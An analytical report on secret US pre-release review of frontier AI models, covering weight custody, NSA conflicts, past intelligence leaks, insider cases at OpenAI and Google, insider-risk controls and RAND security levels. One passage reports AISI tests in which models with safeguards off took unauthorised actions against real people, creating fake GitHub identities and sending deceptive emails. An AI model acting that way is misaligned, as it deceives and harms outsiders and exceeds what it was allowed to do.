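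It isn't clear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes them to be the developer's own staff, who would then have to do without their newest model for up to a month. That would guard against insiders at the company, but it would be a big concession from companies that use unreleased models in their own work. If the phrase refers to government employees, it is an ordinary limit on how many officials can access the model, which would guard against insiders in government.

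The restriction to closed models is odd from a security point of view, because a check before release is worth more for an open model, whose developer can't recall the weights once they are published. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted to help American companies compete with China. A voluntary American review would not have reached Chinese developers, and officials can download a published model without permission. But the exemption also means that American open models are not reviewed before release, the one stage when a warning could still help.

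### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a non-profit legal group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four parts of the government on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group argued that the order classifies only the tests used to decide which models are covered, and that the framework itself appeared to be unclassified. A White House official had implied the same to Axios, saying that officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

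In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

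Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that accompanied the refusal. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in August. They may have classified all or part of the document after describing it to a group of companies.

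In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists. If so, a water utility that wasn't already a customer of a leading AI company probably had little chance of being considered.

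No version of the text seems to have been published by early December. The table separates what the government has acknowledged in writing from claims that rely on unnamed sources.

| Reported fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| A seven-page framework dated 31 July exists | Government index of withheld records |
| Officials told developers which partners could have early access | Government index of withheld records |
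| The framework was complete by the deadline | Unnamed White House official |
| It covers only closed models | Unnamed people briefed on the meetings |
| Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees | Unnamed people briefed on the meetings |

Even if the unnamed sources are right, a "high-security environment" could mean anything from a locked server room to a network that no outsider has ever broken into. US intelligence agencies had high-security environments in 2016 and still lost large collections of hacking tools from them.

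### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. Investigators found that a contractor, Harold Martin, and an NSA employee, Nghia Pho, had each taken secret material home. Both went to prison, but prosecutors did not charge either with giving anything to the group.

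The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run commands on another machine without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

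On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Most new infections stopped after a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running.

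The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas patients had to travel further to an emergency department.

The hospitals had had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch, two weeks more than the 45 days allowed for a diligent operator in the head-start calculation, and the health service's technology agency had sent reminders. So the NSA was not solely to blame. But it had known for years about a flaw in software that hospitals depended on, and it failed to keep the exploit safe, which gave criminals and foreign governments a tool they might not have built themselves.

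### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, on 7 March 2017. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had helped write such tools, leaked the documents. After he had disputes with colleagues, the agency took away some of his administrator rights, but he kept a way to regain access. In April 2016 he copied a backup of the whole development archive and then, according to prosecutors, deleted log files to hide what he had done. The first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

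In 2020, Senator Ron Wyden released part of an internal report by a CIA task force. It found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that users had indefinite access to old data. The task force could not determine exactly how much Schulte had taken, but estimated that it was up to 34 terabytes. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks published the material, nearly a year after the theft. The task force thought that if Schulte had secretly given the material to a foreign government instead, the agency might still not have known.

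### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A thief can copy model weights just as someone copied these tools, and the size of the weights offers limited protection. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 10 terabytes, less than a third of what Schulte may have carried out of the CIA.

A stolen model would be worse than EternalBlue in one respect, because it could look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the old ones, and nobody could issue a patch against it. EternalBlue stopped working on each computer that installed one patch, and the NSA could warn Microsoft because it knew which flaw the thieves would use.

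A model also loses its value sooner than an exploit like EternalBlue, which was reportedly useful for over five years. The best open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in about six months. WannaCry ran on ordinary office computers, but a frontier model needs hardware that most criminals couldn't get, though a state like North Korea perhaps could.

The comparison also depends on what the government receives. If officials use a model that stays on the developer's servers, they have no weights to lose, but they could still lose their findings. An NSA tester who uses a new model to find a serious flaw in Windows has something very like EternalBlue.

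The agencies have had almost a decade to improve. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, and nobody has publicly reported a model stolen from it. That is mildly reassuring, but NIST hasn't disclosed how many of those evaluations involved a government copy of the weights, and the CIA's experience shows that thefts can go unnoticed.

### What safe custody would involve

Suppose a developer offers a new hacking model to the NSA 30 days before the developer's partners get it. The developer and the agency first have to agree where it will run. Keeping it on the developer's servers avoids creating a second copy of the weights, but the company could see what officials type, and officials can't enter the details of a classified network. If the agency installs the model on its own machines, its questions stay secret, but it has to guard a copy of the weights. Tests that contain nothing secret could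 run on the developer's servers, leaving a smaller set for a government machine with no internet connection.

Few tests require the model's weights. Officials can measure how well a model writes exploits by querying a version that doesn't refuse. They would need the weights to examine its inner workings, but not to retrain it, which a developer can let them do through a hosted service. If an agency does take a copy, the developer can encrypt it so that it opens only on approved chips, and keep control of the key. A thief who copied a backup, as Schulte did, would then be unable to open it.

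The machine also has to keep the model from reaching the outside world. In July 2026 Britain's AISI tested two models with internet access and with key cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI attributed these actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI is one of the most experienced government testers in the world, so less experienced agencies could easily make the same mistake.

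Schulte, Martin and Pho all had security clearances, so background checks alone are not enough. Each model therefore needs its own short list of people with access, with individual logins and no shared administrator password. If each person had a hypothetical one in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 2 percent with 20 people and about 63 percent with 1,000. Spreading the review across several parts of the administration, as Axios describes, makes it harder to keep the list short.

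The logs should record every session and every attempt to copy the weights, and be stored where the people being logged can't edit them. Somebody also has to read them. The developer has the strongest reason to look for theft, but officials won't want it to read the questions they ask the model. One solution would be to let the developer see who used the model, when, and how much data left the machine, while an inspector with a clearance checks the content.

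The list of permitted uses would need to distinguish testing a model from operating it. An official who wants to use the model against a foreign network should need a new agreement with the developer, as any other customer would.

Officials would have several kinds of findings, which should go to different people. The developer needs to know how the model scored and which requests got past its safeguards. If testers find a flaw in a pump controller, the manufacturer should hear about it within days. The people choosing trusted partners need only a summary.

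On day 30, the agency should delete the weights, any retrained versions and all backups, and the developer should destroy its key. At the rate Neil Chilson described, six new models in three months, an agency that deleted nothing would hold 24 models after a year, while one that deleted each model after 30 days would hold about two at a time. Old models lose value, but the CIA's archive shows the risk of never deleting old material. Officials can keep their test results and buy access once a model is on sale.

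This would all cost money and take up some of the 30 days. Still, most of it is standard practice for protecting valuable secrets, and hosted access removes the hardest part. The reported framework includes secure storage, logs and limits on employees, but no public account mentions deletion, permitted uses or who receives the findings.

### The NSA as standard-setter, judge and possible user

The NSA, which decides which models are covered, both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*) reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, without saying which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

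That wish makes sense for defense, since an agency that tests only the models developers choose to submit could miss a dangerous one. But the agency that applies the definition of "covered" does so in secret, and a broad definition would give it a hacking tool. It could classify more models as covered than the danger to infrastructure justifies, and outsiders would have no way to check. The White House has denied that it oversees all new models, but Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who otherwise welcomed the order, told PBS that he was concerned about how vague the selection process was.

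The conflict is most serious when the NSA finds a flaw. It can help protect hospitals and power companies by telling the manufacturer, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, as it reportedly did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. Since 2017 the government has had a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. But the NSA provides its secretariat, and the rules let disclosure be restricted by agreements with outside partners, which could include a nondisclosure agreement with an AI developer.

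Events in early December suggest that the NSA takes defence seriously. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked them to pause that work, partly for fear that China might steal it. The NSA publicly urged companies to upgrade their encryption, whereas a purely offensive agency might have kept quiet and used the results.

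VandeHei, whose sources are mostly unnamed, also writes that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the reports. If VandeHei is right, the "voluntary" review already works much like a licence for some models. Even if he is wrong, the agency cannot easily prove it while the rules remain secret. The secrecy also makes political favouritism hard to rule out.

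The best argument for leaving the NSA in charge is its expertise. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skills and staff both to attack top models in tests and to handle an encryption emergency. OpenAI has made a similar case for federal involvement, pointing to the government's classified intelligence and secure computing environments. In Britain, AISI, which tests models, is part of a civilian department but can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge. Representative Lori Trahan told Fortune that oversight should be in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Letting a civilian office decide which models are covered, with the NSA as technical adviser, would reduce the conflict and keep the NSA's expertise. But the civilian office would need enough specialists of its own to tell when the NSA was wrong.

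### How much should stay secret

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. There are reasonable grounds for doing so. A description of exactly where models are stored and how they are guarded would help a thief. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to attack, and the group that got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly relied on leaked background details of this kind. Developers may also hesitate to hand over customer lists if anyone can request them, a concern the government cited when it withheld the emails about partners.

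On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that rules known only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see the existing system before it writes a law.

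Their demand for operational details goes too far if it includes the location of models or the design of alarms. The rest of the demand is easier to defend, because a thief couldn't learn where the weights are kept from a rule that two people must approve any copy, or that an agency must delete weights after 30 days. NIST already publishes the security controls that federal agencies use on their own computers, even though foreign hackers can read them.

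Secrecy may also make the scheme less effective. Companies told Semafor that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models for a review they know little about. A smaller developer would want to know how officials will store its most valuable asset before handing it over, but it can currently find out only if it is invited to a briefing.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for review before release and for some classified detail. She wants public answers on five points:

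- what makes a model covered
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what officials will tell the public, and when

For the last point, she proposes annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that senators asked similar questions in August, including which agencies would decide and whether independent experts would take part.

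De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption strength, in bits, above which a product needed review, but kept its assessment methods secret. An official could reply that hacking ability is much harder to express as a single number, and that developers could aim just below any published threshold. De Mooy partly concedes this and suggests a rough public screen, based on a measure such as the computing power used in training, backed by secret tests and updated as models change. Such a screen would sometimes be wrong, but developers would at least know before training whether to expect a review.

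None of her five questions deals with how the government protects a model in its custody. A developer's board and the hospitals that would suffer from a leak have good reason to ask about that too. Officials could answer without revealing anything about a particular model, for example by publishing minimum custody rules and reporting any breach to Congress.

### Independent assessors

Published rules are of limited use if nobody checks whether officials follow them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the NSA's assessments be checked by federally funded research centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and experienced staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they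 would test.

These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds most of their work, and it directly sponsors the relevant centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre's staff might hesitate to tell their main customer that it had misjudged a model. An assessor paid by a civilian agency or by Congress would be freer to disagree with the NSA. Carnegie Mellon's institute also handles flaw reports for Gold Eagle, so giving it this job too would put more secrets in one place.

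Assessors could also leak a model. Sending a second copy of the weights to a research centre would double the number of places to guard, and each extra review could delay defenders' access. The Federation argues that existing contracts and facilities make the cost manageable, but this argument doesn't address the added risk of theft. Assessors could limit that risk by working on the machine the NSA already uses or through hosted access, and they could avoid further delay by finishing within the same 30 days.

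An inspector can check an agency's custody of a model without using the model, so inspections would not add to the number of people who can use it. The inspector needs the access list, the logs, and proof that the agency deleted its copies. At the CIA in 2016, an inspector with this kind of access could have quickly found the shared passwords and uncontrolled drives. The government could start these inspections without settling the harder question of who should judge what a model can do.

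## Insiders at AI developers: the OpenAI and Google cases

Government testers may hold a model for 30 days, but the developer's own staff work with it for months before that. Many of them also know how the company trained it, what it can do and who will get it first. Two federal prosecutions in San Francisco concern engineers accused of seeking this kind of knowledge. One ended in a conviction and the other has not reached trial. Neither involves model weights, and prosecutors have not proved in either case that a foreign government directed the engineer.

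### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the conference room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use the room. He had also used an office productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the conference room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He allegedly left a bag in another room containing his wallet,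 identification and a second recorder.

Prosecutors also say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the device, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He allegedly asked how to trigger recording by speech, listen live through a browser, and encrypt the memory card.

Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025 and allegedly planted the device around 28 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. If that date is right, OpenAI found the device in about two days. OpenAI has not explained why anyone looked behind the television, so luck may have played a part.

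He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not say what he wanted the recordings for. Most of the argument in court so far has been about whether he would flee. The table draws on *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) and on 凤凰网.

| Fact | Prosecutors' account | Defence's account |
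|---|---|---|
| The family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | He was "mere days" from absconding | He bought them over two weeks before the alleged planting, for about two months of paternity leave |
| His wife and son left the day after his arrest | A Saudi military official booked their flight | The official is her brother-in-law, and she left because of a visa problem |
| He has lived in the US for 15 years | He has money, Saudi bank accounts and a foreign government's apparent support | He was weeks away from US citizenship |

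Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in a letter to cover his entire bail, and Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

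The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

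OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in that room could have captured executives discussing other information useful to an attacker, such as when a new hacking model will be ready, which utilities will get it early, or an unfixed weakness in the company's own security. The person planting the recorder needs no access to any model, and software that watches for large file transfers can't detect a microphone that saves sound to a memory card. Guarding against such a recorder requires physical measures such as locks, cameras and regular searches for devices.

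### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), says that he began copying confidential files in 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him evade Google's system for monitoring certain data transfers.

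| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a Chinese startup, offers to make him chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and helps Rongshu raise money |
| 2 May 2023 | He finishes the first series of uploads, more than 500 files in all |
| By 30 May 2023 | He founds his own Chinese company, Zhisuan |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second account, and Google notices |
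| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, searches its logs and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out its first search, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

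Google took 587 days to discover the first uploads, although its own records contained the evidence all along. It noticed the December upload within six days but seems to have relied largely on Ding's word for the next three weeks. Ding copied the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He therefore made the copy after signing the statement. If Google had searched a year and a half of logs on 8 December, it could have confronted him about the 500 files before he downloaded them.

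At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that Google and prosecutors were treating violations of workplace rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one defense lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

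A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage counts against Ding on 20 August. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a Chinese government talent programme and his plans to work with two state-controlled bodies. Chhabria thought this showed at most "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

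On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also imposed a fine, but sources disagree on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

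The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They included specifications for the sixth generation of those chips, which Google did not announce until May 2024, about a year after Ding had taken them. Chip and data-centre designs could help a company train many models and stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which provide only one model that open-weight models may match within months. But the designs are much harder to use, because the thief needs a factory that can make the chips and engineers to build everything around them. There is no public sign that Zhisuan ever managed to use the designs.

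A couple of thousand pages of text also fit easily on a phone, and a limit on outgoing data would probably not stop files this small.

### How an insider-risk programme works

An insider-risk programme combines several measures because each of them misses some kinds of insider.

| Measure | Mostly catches | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before and during employment | People with false CVs or undeclared second jobs | Honest recruits who change later |
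| Least privilege (access only to what a job requires) | Curious, careless or opportunistic staff | Thieves whose job requires the secret |
| Separation of teams | Someone trying to piece together a whole project | Managers who work across teams |
| Approval by two people | A thief acting alone | Two who cooperate, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Logging | Unusual copying or access | Hidden microphones, photographs of a screen, memory |
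| Checks on departing staff | People who gather files before they leave | People who stay |
| Support for staff under foreign pressure | Coerced employees who want a way out | Willing recruits |

**Screening.** Ding began uploading files three years after Google hired him, so a check at hiring in 2019 could not have found the uploads. Repeated checks help more, particularly checks for outside jobs. Ding was openly raising money in China as an executive of one company and then another, and he didn't tell Google about either.

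**Least privilege and separation.** Google had already restricted these secrets to staff whose work related to them, including Ding. Least privilege works better against people like the two Twitter employees in the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, who looked up private information about Saudi dissidents without authorisation and passed it to Saudi officials. Separating teams can limit the damage when someone needs access. For example, an engineer who improves a data centre's scheduling software might need that code but not the plans for a chip two years from release.

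If copying model weights requires a second person's approval, a computer should choose the approver, and the request should state what is being copied and why. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal weights, the chance that both the requester and a randomly chosen approver were willing would be one in a million. A thief who can choose the approver could pick a friend, or someone who routinely approves requests without checking them. People who would never steal may still do a co-worker a favour. In December 2023 another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance so that Ding would seem to be at work while he was in China. The indictment does not accuse that colleague of knowing about the theft.

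Most alarms from monitoring staff activity logs will be false. If a developer has 3,000 staff, three of them thieves, a monitor that flags all three but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag about 33 people, 30 of them innocent. Investigators can narrow the list by combining records. An unusual upload is weak evidence by itself, but it deserves a closer look if the person has just spent five months abroad.

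**Departure checks.** Ding finished his main uploads 238 days before he resigned. A review of only his last 90 days would have found the December files but missed the other 500. For people who worked on the most sensitive projects, it makes sense to search back to their first day on the project.

**Support.** If a foreign government threatens an engineer's relatives and she thinks that reporting it will cost her the job or her visa, she has strong reasons to say nothing. The company can offer her a confidential contact, a lawyer, and a move to less sensitive work on the same pay. This support is probably the cheapest measure in the table, and the only one that gives a coerced employee a reason to come forward.

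A 2026 proposal would also have developers assess the AI agents working inside their systems under the same insider-risk rules as their staff.

### What developers promise

Leading developers have adopted many of these measures, but their public commitments are weakest on insiders who work for states. In May 2025, days before announcing its two-person rule for access to weights, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the security its models need. The revised standard still covered theft by most employees, but it excluded employees compromised by a state and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request lasting access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had designed the standard mainly to keep models from criminals and terrorists, so the exclusion was consistent with its purpose. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that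 the change could exclude many staff, who are also the people best placed to steal a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for least privilege and monitoring. It mainly lists controls and does not clearly promise that they will stop an employee who is working for a foreign state. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone further in practice, with fingerprint locks, computers kept off the internet, and projects that only approved staff could discuss.

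Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels. It recommends the second level for a model that gives hackers serious help, but RAND expects only the third level and above to withstand insider threats.

These limits are defensible because stopping a trained agent with a legitimate job is extremely hard, and a company that promised to do it would probably fail. But the foreign states that might attack infrastructure can also recruit the developers' staff.

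### Slower research and suspicion by nationality

Security rules take up researchers' time. If 500 researchers each needed two approvals a day and waited 15 minutes for each, they would lose 250 hours a day, equal to the work of 31 people. If only the 20 who copy weights needed approval, the loss would be ten hours. Developers can therefore limit the lost time by reserving the strictest rules for the few things that would do the most harm if stolen.

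Separating teams has a drawback that is harder to measure. People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that under the company's rules, staff knew either everything about a project or nothing. A safety researcher not on the approved list may not learn about a dangerous ability until late in a model's development.

Both defendants are foreign nationals, but employers who distrusted everyone from the same countries would be treating many people unfairly. In 2022, researchers from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those from the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Such distrust would also be poor security, because it would draw attention away from thieves of other nationalities and make honest staff less willing to report pressure from abroad.

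The Justice Department has faced this criticism before. In 2022 it ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, after complaints that it had encouraged suspicion of scientists with Chinese ties. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. He nevertheless let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360. The evidence of theft against Ding was strong, but the evidence fell short on whom the theft was meant to benefit, which was the question where his nationality mattered most.

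Employers have to consider whether a foreign state could put pressure on an employee, including through family in an authoritarian country. They can ask every employee with sensitive access the same questions about outside jobs, debts, foreign travel and threats to relatives. The answers will differ by country, but the company will have a reason other than nationality for any restriction.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

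On 9 October 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

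Part of the dispute concerns METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

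Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator needs confidential information to test a model properly, and a researcher might share more than the rules allow for good reasons. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from other staff to judge whether dismissal was fair.

OpenAI had an earlier dispute like this in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign states. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his warning to the board had not led to his dismissal. Even if the company was right both times, employees may conclude that discussing safety with outsiders is risky,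 including some who have noticed a real danger.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives insiders limited protection. It bars large AI developers from punishing staff who work on serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

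Developers could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in writing what staff may tell each evaluator, and by having someone outside the researcher's chain of command review any dismissal over such disclosures. The strictest insider controls, those on model weights, need not hinder whistleblowing, because a researcher warning that a model can attack power stations might need to disclose a test result or an internal email, but never the weights. A company can therefore guard its weights closely and still be fairly lenient about documents that someone shares with a regulator or an approved evaluator to report a danger.

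## RAND's security levels and the theft of model weights

How closely a developer needs to guard its weights depends on who might try to steal them. AI companies often describe the level of protection with a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. A developer at SL1 can probably keep out amateurs, while one at SL5 might keep out the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority.

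RAND concentrated on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything that makes a frontier model expensive, including computing power, data and research. They are also easier to protect than the model's design, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, whereas many staff need to know the design and can take that knowledge with them when they leave.

### How RAND built the scale

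RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. With their help, it listed 38 ways to attack a developer to get its model weights, in nine categories. It included an attack if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret, or if most experts who commented thought the attack was likely to appear.

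| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | A hacker exploits a server that nobody has patched |
| Misusing credentials | An employee gives a password to a fake help desk |
| Defeating the access control system | The login software has a hidden back door |
| Going around the main defences | A researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a less secure server |
| Attacks specific to AI | Someone trains an imitation on the model's answers |
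| Unusual routes to data | A spy picks up signals that leak from a computer |
| Physical access | A visitor plugs a device into a machine |
| Supply chain | A supplier's software contains malicious code |
| Human intelligence | A foreign agency bribes or threatens an employee |

RAND then defined five classes of attacker. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, the matching security level had to include a defence against it. Eight attacks were probably beyond criminals and insiders but possible for states, so defences against them appear only at the top two levels.

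The scores are rounded opinions from experts, who mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought the measures in SL3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable attackers. The experts therefore agreed much less about the requirements for SL4 and SL5 than about those for SL1 and SL2. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a standard that a company can formally pass.

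A developer also can't make up for a gap in one category with extra effort in another. Excellent encryption, for example, won't protect the weights if someone has forgotten about an unencrypted backup.

### What each level demands

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, two-step login, software updates usually within two weeks |
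| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, stronger encryption, physical login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, an insider-risk programme |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
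| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, specially built hardware |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good security practice. SL2 doesn't account for insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 assumes the attacker already has an advantage, such as access to an employee's account or knowledge of a flaw that nobody else knows about.

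From SL3 upwards, RAND asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of all failing would be one in 100 with two layers and one in 10,000 with four. But layers are rarely fully independent. One administrator may control several, or they may all run on the same flawed operating system.

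The states that SL4 is meant to stop can run such operations more than 100 times a year. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software alone at critical points. For example, a developer uses hardware to prevent anyone from editing the security logs. It also delays any change to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that an intruder can't propose and approve a change overnight.

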